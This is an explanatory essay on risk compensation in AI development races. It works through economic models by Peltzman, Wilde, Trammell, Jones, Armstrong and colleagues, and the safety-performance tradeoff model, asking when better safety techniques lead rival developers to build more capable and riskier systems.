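# Risk compensation in AI races: when safer techniques lead rivals to go faster

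## What risk compensation is and why rivalry matters

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely, and a parent may watch an infant less carefully in a bath seat designed to prevent drowning. The added risk cancels part of the safety gain, and in principle it can cancel all of it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), who give the bath seat example, credit Lave and Weber (1970) with the hypothesis and the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) with its first rigorous application, to American car safety rules. In the 2020s, AI policy researchers applied the same idea to AI, asking whether better safety techniques lower the chance of a catastrophe when rival companies or states can use the improvement to build more capable systems, release them earlier or develop them faster.

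Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive model of AI competition with the political scientist Robert Trager, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with human values with little loss of performance, and they explain the method to every relevant company and government. Some years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as those they deployed before the discovery. The method works, but the companies have used it to deploy systems that would otherwise have been too dangerous, because each wants to outcompete the others. Modeling Cooperation says this can happen under certain conditions, and most of the dispute is about how often those conditions hold.

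### Direct and behavioural effects

Let R be the probability of a disaster, s the quality of the available safety techniques, and c whatever the developer chooses that raises risk: the capability of its system, how widely it deploys the system, or how fast it works. A small improvement in s changes R by

dR/ds = ∂R/∂s + (∂R/∂c)(dc/ds)

The term ∂R/∂s is the direct effect, the change in risk if the developer's behaviour stays the same. It is negative because a safety technique that works lowers the risk from a given system. The product (∂R/∂c)(dc/ds) is the behavioural effect, which is the extra capability or speed the developer chooses because of the technique, multiplied by the risk each extra unit adds. The sum, dR/ds, is the change in net catastrophic risk, the overall probability of disaster after everyone has adjusted.

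The offset is the share of the direct benefit that the change in behaviour undoes:

offset = −(∂R/∂c)(dc/ds) / (∂R/∂s)

so that dR/ds = (1 − offset) × ∂R/∂s. Net risk falls when the offset is below 1, stays put when it equals 1, and rises when it is above 1.

Suppose a developer's planned system carries a 10% chance of disaster, and a new technique would cut that to 4% if the plan stayed the same. The direct benefit is 6 percentage points. If the developer responds to the technique by making the system somewhat more capable, and the risk rises to 6%, it loses 2 of the 6 points, a partial offset of one third. If it expands the plan until the risk is 10% again, the offset is complete. If it attempts something far more ambitious, with a 13% chance of disaster, it adds 9 points of risk, which is 1.5 times the direct benefit, and everyone would have been safer without the technique.

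Traffic researchers use an equivalent measure. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, writes the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if behaviour stayed the same, so his f is the offset with its sign reversed. A positive f means that people become more careful after a safety measure. Fastening a seat belt, for instance, might remind a driver that crashes happen. Evans dislikes the term "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation into the name of an observation. His objection has some force. Cars with a new safety device may crash more than expected because the device made their drivers bolder, or because bold drivers were the ones who bought it, and only the first is risk compensation. Timing also complicates measurement, because a developer may need years to turn a safety technique into a more ambitious product, and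 an offset measured before then will look too small.

### Peltzman's driver and Wilde's thermostat

Long before economists formalised the idea, people argued that better roads were a waste of effort because motorists would only drive faster. The traffic researcher Smeed, whom Evans quotes, replied in 1949 that this tendency probably always exists, but that he saw no reason why it should always restore exactly the old number of accidents. The two main theories of risk compensation differ on whether changes in behaviour fully cancel the safety gain.

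Peltzman treated the driver as a consumer who accepts a higher chance of death in exchange for more "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and saved time. As he put it in a passage reproduced in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, "More speed, thrills, etc., can be obtained only by forgoing some safety." A safety device reduces the risk added by each extra bit of speed, so a rational driver chooses more intensity, just as a consumer buys more of a good when its price falls. This rational form of risk compensation is called the Peltzman effect, and it doesn't require drivers to be reckless or to misjudge the danger.

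In an example from LibreTexts, an online textbook, driving intensity equals the quality of the car's safety features multiplied by the accident risk the driver accepts. The driver's satisfaction is (1 − risk) × intensity. With safety features at 1, the best choice is a risk of 50%, which gives an intensity of 0.5. (The textbook uses unrealistically high risks to make its graph readable.) If the safety features double to 2, the driver maximises (1 − risk) × 2 × risk. The 2 multiplies every option equally, so the best risk is still 50%, and intensity doubles to 1. An engineer who assumed unchanged driving would have expected risk to fall to 25%, but the increase in intensity offsets that entire reduction.

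That result depends on the assumed tastes. When intensity adds less risk than before, the driver is tempted to choose more of it, which economists call the substitution effect. The driver is also better off and can have both more intensity and less risk, which they call the income effect. In the textbook case the two effects cancel exactly, leaving risk unchanged. If the pleasure of intensity instead levels off, with satisfaction equal to (1 − risk) × intensity / (1 + intensity), the same doubling of safety lowers risk from about 41% to 37%. Unchanged driving would have lowered it to 21%, so the offset is roughly three quarters. If the substitution effect is the stronger of the two, risk rises. Peltzman's theory therefore allows an offset of any size, and the size in a given case has to be measured. Peltzman estimated that the offset to the American rules was nearly complete. In a later interview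 with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called that study "primitive" and said the continuing debate was about the size of the response, with little dispute over the basic theory.

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), the psychologist Gerald Wilde made the stronger claim that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains this "target level of risk" by comparison with a thermostat. When the risk people perceive differs from their target, they become bolder or more careful. Their behaviour changes the accident toll, which in turn changes the risk they perceive. On this account, a safety device affects the accident rate only temporarily, as a warm day affects the temperature of a room with a thermostat. The average rate changes only if the target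 does.

The encyclopaedia gives the example of a cigarette that is half as deadly. If concern for health is all that limits smoking, smokers will smoke twice as many. Fewer people will quit and more will start, so deaths from smoking will rise. But people will also give up other unhealthy habits, and the total death rate from lifestyle will stay about the same. Wilde's theory is thus about risk per person or per hour of activity, and is compatible with large falls in deaths per cigarette or per kilometre driven.

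An offset of one third is an ordinary result in Peltzman's theory, but Wilde has to explain it by supposing that people have not yet noticed the change, that they persistently misjudge the danger, or that their target level of risk has changed. This makes Wilde's theory bolder but also hard to test, since nobody can observe a target directly and a defender can attribute any lasting fall in accidents to a change in it. Wilde also expects little from engineering and prefers to motivate people to be safer, for example by rewarding workers who avoid accidents, whereas Peltzman's theory implies that engineering can help a great deal wherever people gain little from extra intensity.

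Peltzman's theory applies to AI catastrophe more easily than Wilde's. Wilde's thermostat model requires feedback about the level of risk, which drivers get by hearing about a steady stream of accidents. A disaster that can happen only once provides no such feedback. Developers would have to rely on forecasts, test results and near misses, which can mislead them for a long time without anything to correct the error. Peltzman's theory requires only that decision-makers have some belief about how much extra performance increases risk. Formal work on AI races has mostly followed him in this respect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), for example, assumes that teams maximise their expected payoff.

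### Moral hazard and crowding out

Moral hazard can also make a safety effort disappoint, but it calls for a different remedy. It arises when the harm from a risky act shifts from the person who decides to somebody else. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) distinguishes this from risk compensation, which begins when a given act becomes less likely to cause harm. A law that capped an AI company's liability for accidents would create moral hazard, because the company's systems would be as dangerous as before but it would have less reason to care. If the company instead took more risks because an alignment technique had halved the chance of an accident, that would be risk compensation, since the technique doesn't change who bears the harm.

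Crowding out means that one party's safety work leads another to do less of its own. Suppose academics publish a set of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a company responds by moving half its testing staff to other projects. If the company's systems are no more capable than planned, c has not changed, but s has risen by less than the academics contributed. A company may well cut its own safety team and also release a stronger model. An observer who sees only that risk failed to fall cannot tell whether the company did less safety work, released a stronger model, or did both. A rule that requires a minimum amount of in-house safety work would address crowding out, but would not by itself stop the company from building a more capable system.

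### The tradeoff that makes compensation possible

A developer can use a safety gain to improve performance only if it faces a safety-performance tradeoff, meaning that, at a given state of knowledge, it can get more capability or speed only by accepting more risk. Modeling Cooperation compares this to the tradeoff between risk and return on the stock market, because a company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided no disaster occurs. A safety breakthrough lets the company keep the same performance at lower risk, get higher performance at the same risk, or settle somewhere in between.

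How far a developer moves depends on how much it was holding back, meaning how far it kept capability, deployment or speed below what it would choose if safety were no concern. Suppose a company could field a system at capability level 100 but stops at 60 because it fears an accident. If such systems become safer, it may go to 80. A company that ignores safety is already at 100, and if higher levels are unavailable or far too expensive, it has reached its performance limit. It cannot use the safer technique to go further, so the whole direct safety benefit remains. Modeling Cooperation points out that small safety improvements may therefore do the most good among developers who care least about safety, because careful developers may respond by giving up some of the caution that was keeping risk down. The group adds that a safety gain might also encourage research that raises the performance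 limit, in which case even developers at the limit would compensate somewhat, though probably less.

### What rivalry adds

Risk compensation doesn't require a competitor. Peltzman's driver can take more risks even when alone on the road. Modeling Cooperation accepts that worrying amounts of risk compensation can occur without competition, but expects that competition, a lack of regulation and harms that fall on outsiders will often make it worse.

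One reason rivalry matters is that it can raise the reward for taking risks. A commuter who drives slightly faster saves a minute, but in a race slightly more performance can decide who wins, and the winner may collect most of the benefit. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing over a dangerous military technology and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in earlier laboratory contests often took greater risks when doing so improved their standing relative to others. In Peltzman's terms, rivalry makes intensity more valuable, and in Wilde's it raises the target level of risk, which depends on what people expect to gain from risky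 behaviour.

The harm from a disaster would spread more widely than the prize for winning, reaching the developer's rivals and people who never took part in the race. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore accept more risk than the group as a whole would want. This gap exists even without a safety technique, but the technique lets each developer go faster at less risk to itself.

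Rivals also respond to one another. Armstrong and colleagues imagine each team reducing its precautions "a little bit, then a little bit more" in response to the others. This can enlarge the response to a safety technique. Suppose the technique would lead each of two developers, taken alone, to add one unit of capability, and each also matches half of whatever the other adds. Each adds 1, then a half in response to the other's 1, then a quarter, and so on, up to a total of 2, so rivalry doubles dc/ds. Rivalry can also dampen the compensation. If each developer instead pulls back by half of whatever the other adds, perhaps because the race looks less winnable, each ends up adding only two thirds of a unit.

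How hard a developer fights to win depends on how much it minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with enmity, a number e between 0 and 1. They give a team's own safe success a value of 1, a disaster a value of 0, and a rival's safe success a value of 1 − e. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A team that is certain to lose to a perfectly safe rival would accept a probability of disaster of up to e in order to win instead. Even e = 0.2, which sounds like mild dislike, means accepting up to a 20% chance of catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they would otherwise lag behind a rival, which on this scale would not require extreme hostility.

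A team will accept still more risk if it distrusts its rival's competence. Stafford and colleagues note that a state may deploy a risky technology early partly to keep its opponent from cutting corners. If the team with e = 0.2 believes that the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing the disaster, losing is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to it, and it will accept a risk of up to 28% to win. Sharing a safety technique works against compensation here. If the technique cuts the rival's risk to 2%, losing is worth about 0.78, and the team will accept a risk of no more than about 22%. This removes most of the risk that the team would accept for fear of the rival's accident, but not the 20% that it would accept out of enmity alone.

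## Theory: a single developer

A developer with no rivals can respond to a safety technique by taking so much extra risk that a disaster becomes more likely. Philip Trammell shows how in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), using a model simple enough to solve by hand. Earlier formal work on AI competition had concentrated on several firms, and he wanted to explain why risk compensation occurs even with only one.

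### Solving the model

In Trammell's model, people outside an AI company first decide how much safety work to do, S. The company then chooses C, which is how capable its system is or how widely it deploys the system. This order leaves the most room for compensation. If the company fixed its plans before outsiders added safety work, it could not raise C in response, and any technique that worked would lower risk. Trammell thinks reality lies between these two cases, because people respond to one another's work, but only after a lag. He also assumes that the company does no safety work of its own, so outside work cannot crowd it out.

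One of his examples of safety work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models more reliable, which he suggests may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

In the model, a system either causes an existential catastrophe as soon as the company deploys it or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

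P = e^(−C/S)

Survival is certain at C = 0, becomes less likely as C rises, and becomes more likely as S rises. C = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so a developer at C = 0 may still have some AI.

The company's utility is 0 if the catastrophe happens and C + k if it doesn't. The formula is this simple because Trammell defines a unit of C as the increase in capability that adds one unit of utility. The number k is the value the company puts on life without the risky system. It is positive if the company prefers such a life to the catastrophe, zero if it thinks the two are equally bad, and negative if it thinks such a life is worse.

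The company chooses C to maximise its expected utility, e^(−C/S)(C + k). The derivative with respect to C is

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

which is zero when C + k = S. The best choice and the resulting probability of survival are therefore

C = S − k  and  P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If S is less than k, the company stays at C = 0 and survival is certain.

An extra unit of C raises the company's utility by a fraction 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by a fraction 1/S. The company stops increasing C when the two fractions are equal. Doubling S halves the proportional loss, so C + k must double to restore the balance. When k = 0, C itself doubles, which completely offsets the increase in S. C/S therefore doesn't change, and the probability of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does.

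When k is positive, doubling S leads the company to more than double C. Suppose k = 1. At S = 1 the company chooses C = 0, and survival is certain. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival falls to 61%. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and the probability falls to 47%. If the company had kept C at 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, the probability of survival would have risen to 78%. The company's choices are still rational. Its expected utility rises from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.9, because the value it gets from the extra capability outweighs the extra risk.

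When k is negative, C less than doubles and safety work raises the probability of survival. With k = −1, that probability rises from 22% at S = 2 to 29% at S = 4.

For small improvements, the offset in this model is S/(S − k), which is also the percentage by which C rises when S rises by 1%. With k = 1, the offset is 2 at S = 2 and about 1.3 at S = 4. With k = −1, it is 0.8 at S = 4. A company with a positive k has a larger offset because it values life without the system, which makes it the most cautious at any given S and gives it more room to become less cautious as S rises. It is still the safest at a given S. At S = 2, the chance of survival is 61% if k = 1, 37% if k = 0 and 22% if k = −1.

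In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies a similar problem, and his figures give a rough idea of how large k might be. In his model, an AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. A planner who has no rival and cares about everyone's welfare decides how long to run it. In the version where utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the mathematics is the same as in Trammell's model. C is the growth rate times the number of years the AI runs, S is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, and k is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at around $40,000 per person, so k is about 6.

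If the yearly risk is 2%, then S = 5, which is less than k, so the planner never runs the AI. If the yearly risk is 1%, then S = 10 and C = 4, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and consumption grows 55-fold. Halving the yearly risk therefore raises the total risk of extinction from zero to 33%. By the same formula, halving it again, to 0.5%, would lead the planner to run the AI for 140 years at a total risk of 50%. Jones says he made up the yearly risks, so these results illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

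### When capability reaches a limit

A planner who accepts that 50% risk still wants more consumption after it has grown a million-fold. Trammell's basic model is extreme in the same way, because it has no performance limit. Suppose instead that C cannot go above 3, and that k is still 1. The company reaches the limit at S = 4, where the probability of survival is 47%. It can't respond to further safety work by raising C, so the probability of survival rises to 74% at S = 10 and 90% at S = 30. The table gives the probability of survival after the company has chosen C.

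| Safety work (S) | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 1, with C at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 33% | 37% | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 36% | 37% | 38% | 90% |

In the last column, survival follows a U-shape, which Trammell expects to be typical when k is positive and capability has a limit. He gives the example of aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. The first safety improvements therefore led to more crashes by making flying worthwhile. Once planes were widely used, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from recklessness. Ignoring safety entirely would get passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved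 on the safety video.

The example switches halfway through from total crashes to crashes per flight. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the total probability matters. Trammell's P is a total, because C includes how widely the company deploys its system. An AI could therefore become safer per use but more dangerous overall.

A hard limit also makes the offset drop abruptly from more than complete to nothing. Trammell finds this implausible and expects some room for compensation always to remain, because the benefits of capability probably level off gradually. Jones's model behaves this way when he gives utility an upper bound, so that even infinite consumption has finite value. With his risk-aversion parameter set at 2, the planner still refuses to run the AI at a yearly risk of 2%, but at 1% accepts a total risk of 4.4%. Applying Jones's formula to lower yearly risks gives a total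 of 5.3% at 0.5% a year, 2.6% at 0.1% and 0.5% at 0.01%. The total risk rises and then falls, as in the capped version of Trammell's model, but it peaks at little more than 5% because extra consumption soon stops being worth the risk.

Trammell and Jones both treat every catastrophe as equally bad, so compensation can affect only its probability. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a case where compensation affects severity instead. A climber uses chalk, a safety device that helps her climb higher, so she falls from a height that could kill her rather than from about four feet. Similarly, a safety measure might postpone an AI system's first failure until the system is powerful enough to do far more damage. This argument holds only if a failure eventually happens, since giving the climber chalk would be harmless if it prevented the fall altogether.

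### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell applies Peltzman's price argument to AI, treating the lost probability of survival as the price of capability. Under P = e^(−C/S), doubling S lets the company have twice as much capability at the same probability of survival. Safety work therefore reduces the probability of survival the company has to give up for a given level of capability.

He compares the company to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes, with carrots standing for capability and potatoes for survival. If the government pays for better carrot-farming technology, carrots become cheaper. A shopper who likes a certain ratio of carrots to potatoes in her stew will use some of the saved money to buy more potatoes, but one who sees the two as interchangeable will switch to carrots. A government that wanted people to eat more potatoes would therefore be unwise to rely on carrot technology.

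The company's response to a safer technique depends on k. When k = 0, capability and survival are each worthless without the other, and the company uses the whole safety improvement to gain capability, leaving P unchanged. When k is positive, survival has value even without capability, so the company can do without capability while pursuing it is very risky, and pursues much more of it when the risk falls.

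These conclusions don't depend on the exponential formula. They apply whenever safety work stretches the curve of survival against capability sideways, so that the company can have, say, 1.5 times as much capability at every probability of survival. One reader of Trammell's post pointed out that the exponential curve starts to fall as soon as C rises above 0, whereas some useful AI surely poses no existential threat. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the top of that harmless range, and offered P = 1 − C²/S as a curve that starts out flat. With k = 0, the company then chooses C = √(S/3), and the probability of survival is two-thirds whatever the value of S. With k = 1, safety work still backfires, but much less severely, with the probability of survival falling from 89% at S = 1 to 80% at S = 5 and 78% at S = 8.

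Trammell says that his results also hold for P = S/(C + S), but this example works less well because P falls so slowly as C rises. When S is above k and there is no performance limit, the company always gains from more capability, so it has no best choice and the probability of survival tends to zero.

A technique may also help some systems more than others. Suppose that k = 1 and that the company can build either a moderate system (C = 1) with a 61% chance of survival or an ambitious one (C = 3) with a 22% chance. Its expected utility is 1.2 from the moderate system and 0.9 from the ambitious one, so it builds the moderate one. If a technique raises the moderate system's chance of survival to 90%, the company still builds that system, and the probability of survival rises from 61% to 90%. If a different technique raises only the ambitious system's chance, to 50%, the expected utility from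 that system rises to 2. The company then builds the ambitious system instead, and the probability of survival falls from 61% to 50%.

Trammell argues that safety improvements on average help the more ambitious systems more, at least over some range. Survival is certain at C = 0, so safety work cannot improve it there, and the benefit must grow on average as C rises from zero. He expects the reverse close to the performance limit, where safety work would reduce how much capability a developer must give up for a given increase in the chance of survival.

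### When the company misjudges its safety

The company in Trammell's basic model knows the probability of survival exactly. Mistakes can strengthen its response, weaken it or leave its direction unchanged.

If the company believes that S is twice its true value, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, this overestimate reduces the probability of survival from 61% to 22%. Doubling the true value of S to 4 reduces it further, to 17%. Overconfidence lowers the probability of survival at every level of S, but safety work backfires in this case whether or not the company is overconfident.

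Misjudging how much an improvement helps can change the result more fundamentally. When k = 0, a well-informed company always ends up with a 37% chance of survival. If the company instead thinks S reduces risk as much as S² really would, it multiplies C by four when S rises from 1 to 2, and survival falls to 14%. If it thinks S reduces risk only as much as the square root of S would, it merely doubles C when S rises from 1 to 4, and survival rises to 61%. Safety work thus does more good when developers underestimate its effect.

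### Restraint and the two conditions

Trammell gives two conditions under which a developer's response should typically more than offset the benefit of safety work. The developer must prefer not deploying to the disaster, and it must currently get far less from deployment than it would if safety were no concern. He still expects most offsets to be partial, because the second condition often fails and developers take time to respond even when it holds.

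Most people would presumably meet the first condition. But the model also assumes that a developer who stays at C = 0 faces no risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) question in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If a dangerous technology already exists, further progress may produce a solution sooner and may make society rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. If AI progress has these benefits, some of the extra capability that follows a safety improvement will reduce other dangers, and the offset will be smaller than the 2024 model implies.

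The second condition concerns how much the danger restrains people. Trammell's example is heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol, a fact he attributes to how few people use something so dangerous. If heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people than alcohol does. Ordinary drivers and airline pilots have much less to gain from ignoring safety than racing drivers do.

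The risk of ordinary business losses can also lead a firm to show restraint. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on cybersecurity. More capable AI is more productive, but in the case Choi studies, the firm also gives it wider access to data and other systems, so a breach does more damage. When potential losses are high, the firm deploys less AI than it would without the risk, and it may reduce deployment as the AI becomes more capable.

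In Choi's profit formula, extra deployment can also more than offset an improvement in security, so that expected losses rise. If the AI's capability is 4 and the firm's organisational readiness is 5, a firm with no security risk would deploy 9 units of AI. If the severity of a breach is 4, the firm deploys only 2 units and expects to lose 8 to breaches. If better access controls cut the severity to 1, the firm deploys 6 units and its expected losses rise to 12. Cutting the severity to 0.36 raises deployment to 7.6 units, fairly close to the limit of 9, and expected losses fall back to about 9. The firm bears these losses itself, and its profit rises with each cut in severity.

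A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that AI developers were showing any meaningful restraint. If they weren't, they would have no caution to give up, and safety work would simply lower risk. The commenter thought this might remain true until AI succeeded spectacularly or ended in disaster.

Trammell largely agreed about the situation in May 2024. AI systems were then neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were not holding developers back much. He expected this to change if developers became able to build systems that could bring about a utopia but carried a large risk of catastrophe. Many developers would then hold back, and each safety improvement would tempt them to go further. He also edited his introduction to say that he did not know whether risk compensation would be large in AI.

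A second model in Jones's paper suggests that longer lives would tempt a cautious decision-maker more than faster growth. The planner again has bounded utility, with the risk-aversion parameter at 2, but now faces a single risk of extinction at the moment of deployment. For an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9%. Even for infinite consumption, the limit is 7.1%. But if the AI that raises growth to 10% also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%. Suppose that the actual risk is 40% and a safety technique reduces it to 25%. A planner who expects only faster growth would not deploy the AI at either level of risk. A planner who also expects longer lives would deploy it once the technique is available, raising the risk of extinction from zero to 25%.

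Jones's planner weighs everyone's interests, which an AI company may not do. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR, Jones warns that entrepreneurs designing AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. A company run by such entrepreneurs would deploy at higher levels of risk than the planner, with or without the safer technique.

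The reader who doubted that developers were showing restraint also argued that much safety work would still be useful if they started to. Developers disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the one who sees the least danger is the most likely to press ahead. Research into how AI systems fail, and how well different precautions work, can bring their estimates closer together. In Trammell's terms, such research changes what developers believe about P without increasing S, so it does not reduce the risk of adding capability. Trammell welcomed the point and said that concern about risk compensation could be a reason to focus safety work on such research. However, a developer who learns from it that a system is safer than it feared may decide to go further.

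## Theory: rival firms choosing between safety and performance

A developer with no rivals holds back only because it fears a disaster, but a firm with rivals must also consider what happens if it holds back and loses. Several formal models describe this choice, with opposite results on whether making safety easier to achieve makes a race less dangerous.

### A race in which safety costs speed

The enmity scale comes from a model by Armstrong and colleagues, which newer work such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) still builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers'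 precautions don't affect this probability. On the enmity scale, a rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the most capable team has a lead of Δ over the second. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent between the two when

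s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, because the second team would overtake it if it were any safer. If its lead is at least as large as e, it chooses total safety. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 20%, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The payoffs also allow equilibria in which the leader is less safe than Δ/e, but in those the second team threatens to cut its own safety so far that it would regret a narrow win.

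Armstrong and colleagues don't vary the cost of safety directly, but the effect of a lower safety tax follows from their equilibrium. Let each unit of safety cost t units of score, so that a team's score is c − ts. To make up a lead of Δ, the second team must now give up Δ/t of safety, and the same calculation gives

s = Δ/(e × t)

In the example, the leader's safety rises from 20% at t = 1 to 40% at t = 0.5 and 100% at t = 0.2. The race becomes safer when precautions slow teams down less, because teams then gain less speed by skipping them. Halving t halves the speed a team gains by skipping a precaution.

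The leader also doesn't use any of the improvement to go faster, so the offset is zero. It gives up ts = Δ/e of its score for safety, which is 0.2 in the example whether t is high or low. A further fall in t makes the leader faster only once it reaches total safety, and by then the extra speed adds no risk.

Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Halving t is then equivalent to doubling µ, and Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher µ always reduces the risk. The table applies their formulas to two teams with e = 1 and µ = 0.5.

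| Cost of safety (t) | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the paper's most surprising result, also shown in the table, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. The result may not hold in less extreme races. *Information in risky technology races*, a discussion of related models, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help, at least in the early and uncertain stages of development. It also cautions against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

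Armstrong's race is extreme because the slightest lead guarantees victory, but reducing the performance lost to safety would help even without this assumption. If a lead only improved a team's odds of winning, skipping a unit of safety would still add t to its score, so a lower t would still weaken the temptation to skip it.

### A race in which safety buys performance

In the safety-performance tradeoff model of Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe (2022), a safety breakthrough can leave risk as high as it was before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this with a curve that shows the highest performance a firm can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, and competition then pushes firms along it towards higher performance and lower safety.

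Two simple formulas reproduce this. They are an illustration and don't come from the web app. Two identical firms each choose a level of performance, p. A firm's system is safe with probability 1 − κp, where κ is the safety it loses for each unit of performance. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the two firms' total performance. Only the winner can cause a disaster. Each firm values a safe win at 1 and a loss or a disaster at 0.

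If κ is 1 percentage point, each firm chooses a performance of 33 and has a 67% chance of a safe result. Another unit of performance would raise a firm's chance of winning by about 1.5% of its current value but lower its chance of a safe result by the same proportion, so neither firm has a reason to change its choice.

A breakthrough now cuts κ to half a point. If both firms stayed at 33, safety would rise to 83%. But another unit of performance now reduces a firm's safety by only 0.6% and still raises its chance of winning by 1.5%. If one firm moves up to 50, it wins 60% of the time with a safety of 75%, and its expected payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.45. The other firm's best response is to go to 62. The first firm responds in turn, and they stop only when both reach 67. Each firm again wins half the time, and safety is back at 67%, so the increase in performance has offset the entire safety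 gain from the breakthrough.

Weaker enmity would make both firms safer. If e were 0.5, for example, safety would settle at 80% for any value of κ, so a better technique still wouldn't help.

Better tradeoffs do increase safety once firms reach the performance limit. Suppose neither firm can go above 80. If κ falls to a quarter of a point, each firm would like to reach 133 but has to stop at 80, where its safety is 80%. If κ falls to a tenth of a point, safety rises to 92%. In the web app, too, total safety stays flat as the tradeoff improves and rises only once firms reach the limit. Modeling Cooperation concludes that, among firms far from the limit, only the largest improvements are guaranteed to increase safety. A funder who judged a research programme by its first few successes could therefore see no benefit and stop too early.

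### When a safety improvement raises the total risk

In the safety-performance tradeoff model, an improvement can even make disaster more likely. Modeling Cooperation says this happens only if the improvement helps at every level of performance and the model uses a particular mathematical rule to decide who wins. It considers both assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

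The announcement doesn't specify the rule, but a contest that depends on the size of a firm's lead can have this effect. If the contest depends instead on a firm's share of total performance, firms have less incentive to keep adding performance as both improve, because going from 100 to 101 changes the ratio less than going from 10 to 11. When the size of the lead decides the contest, an extra unit is worth as much at 100 as at 10. The table compares the two rules with a performance limit of 80. Under the lead-based rule, a firm's chance of winning is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of its lead, and each extra unit adds 0.625 percentage points near a tie.

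| Safety lost per unit of performance (κ) | Safety when the share decides | Safety when the lead decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 67% | 80% |
| 0.5 points | 67% | 60% |
| 0.25 points | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 points | 92% | 92% |

When the lead decides, the first improvement leads both firms to raise performance from 20 to the limit. If they had stayed at 20, their safety would have risen to 90%. Instead it falls to 60%, an offset of 3. The technique has to improve much further before the firms are as safe as they were at the start.

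The lead also decides Armstrong's race, so contests of this kind are not unusual. The stronger reason to doubt a net rise in risk is that it requires the improvement to work at every level of performance. Suppose the technique that halves κ stops working above a performance of 40, so that a firm at 41 is no safer than it would be without the technique. When the share decides the contest, both firms then stop at 40, because going any further would cut their safety from 80% to about 60%. Safety rises from 67% to 80%, although neither firm is near the performance limit. Modeling Cooperation lists such techniques as one of three further ways safety research can reduce risk.

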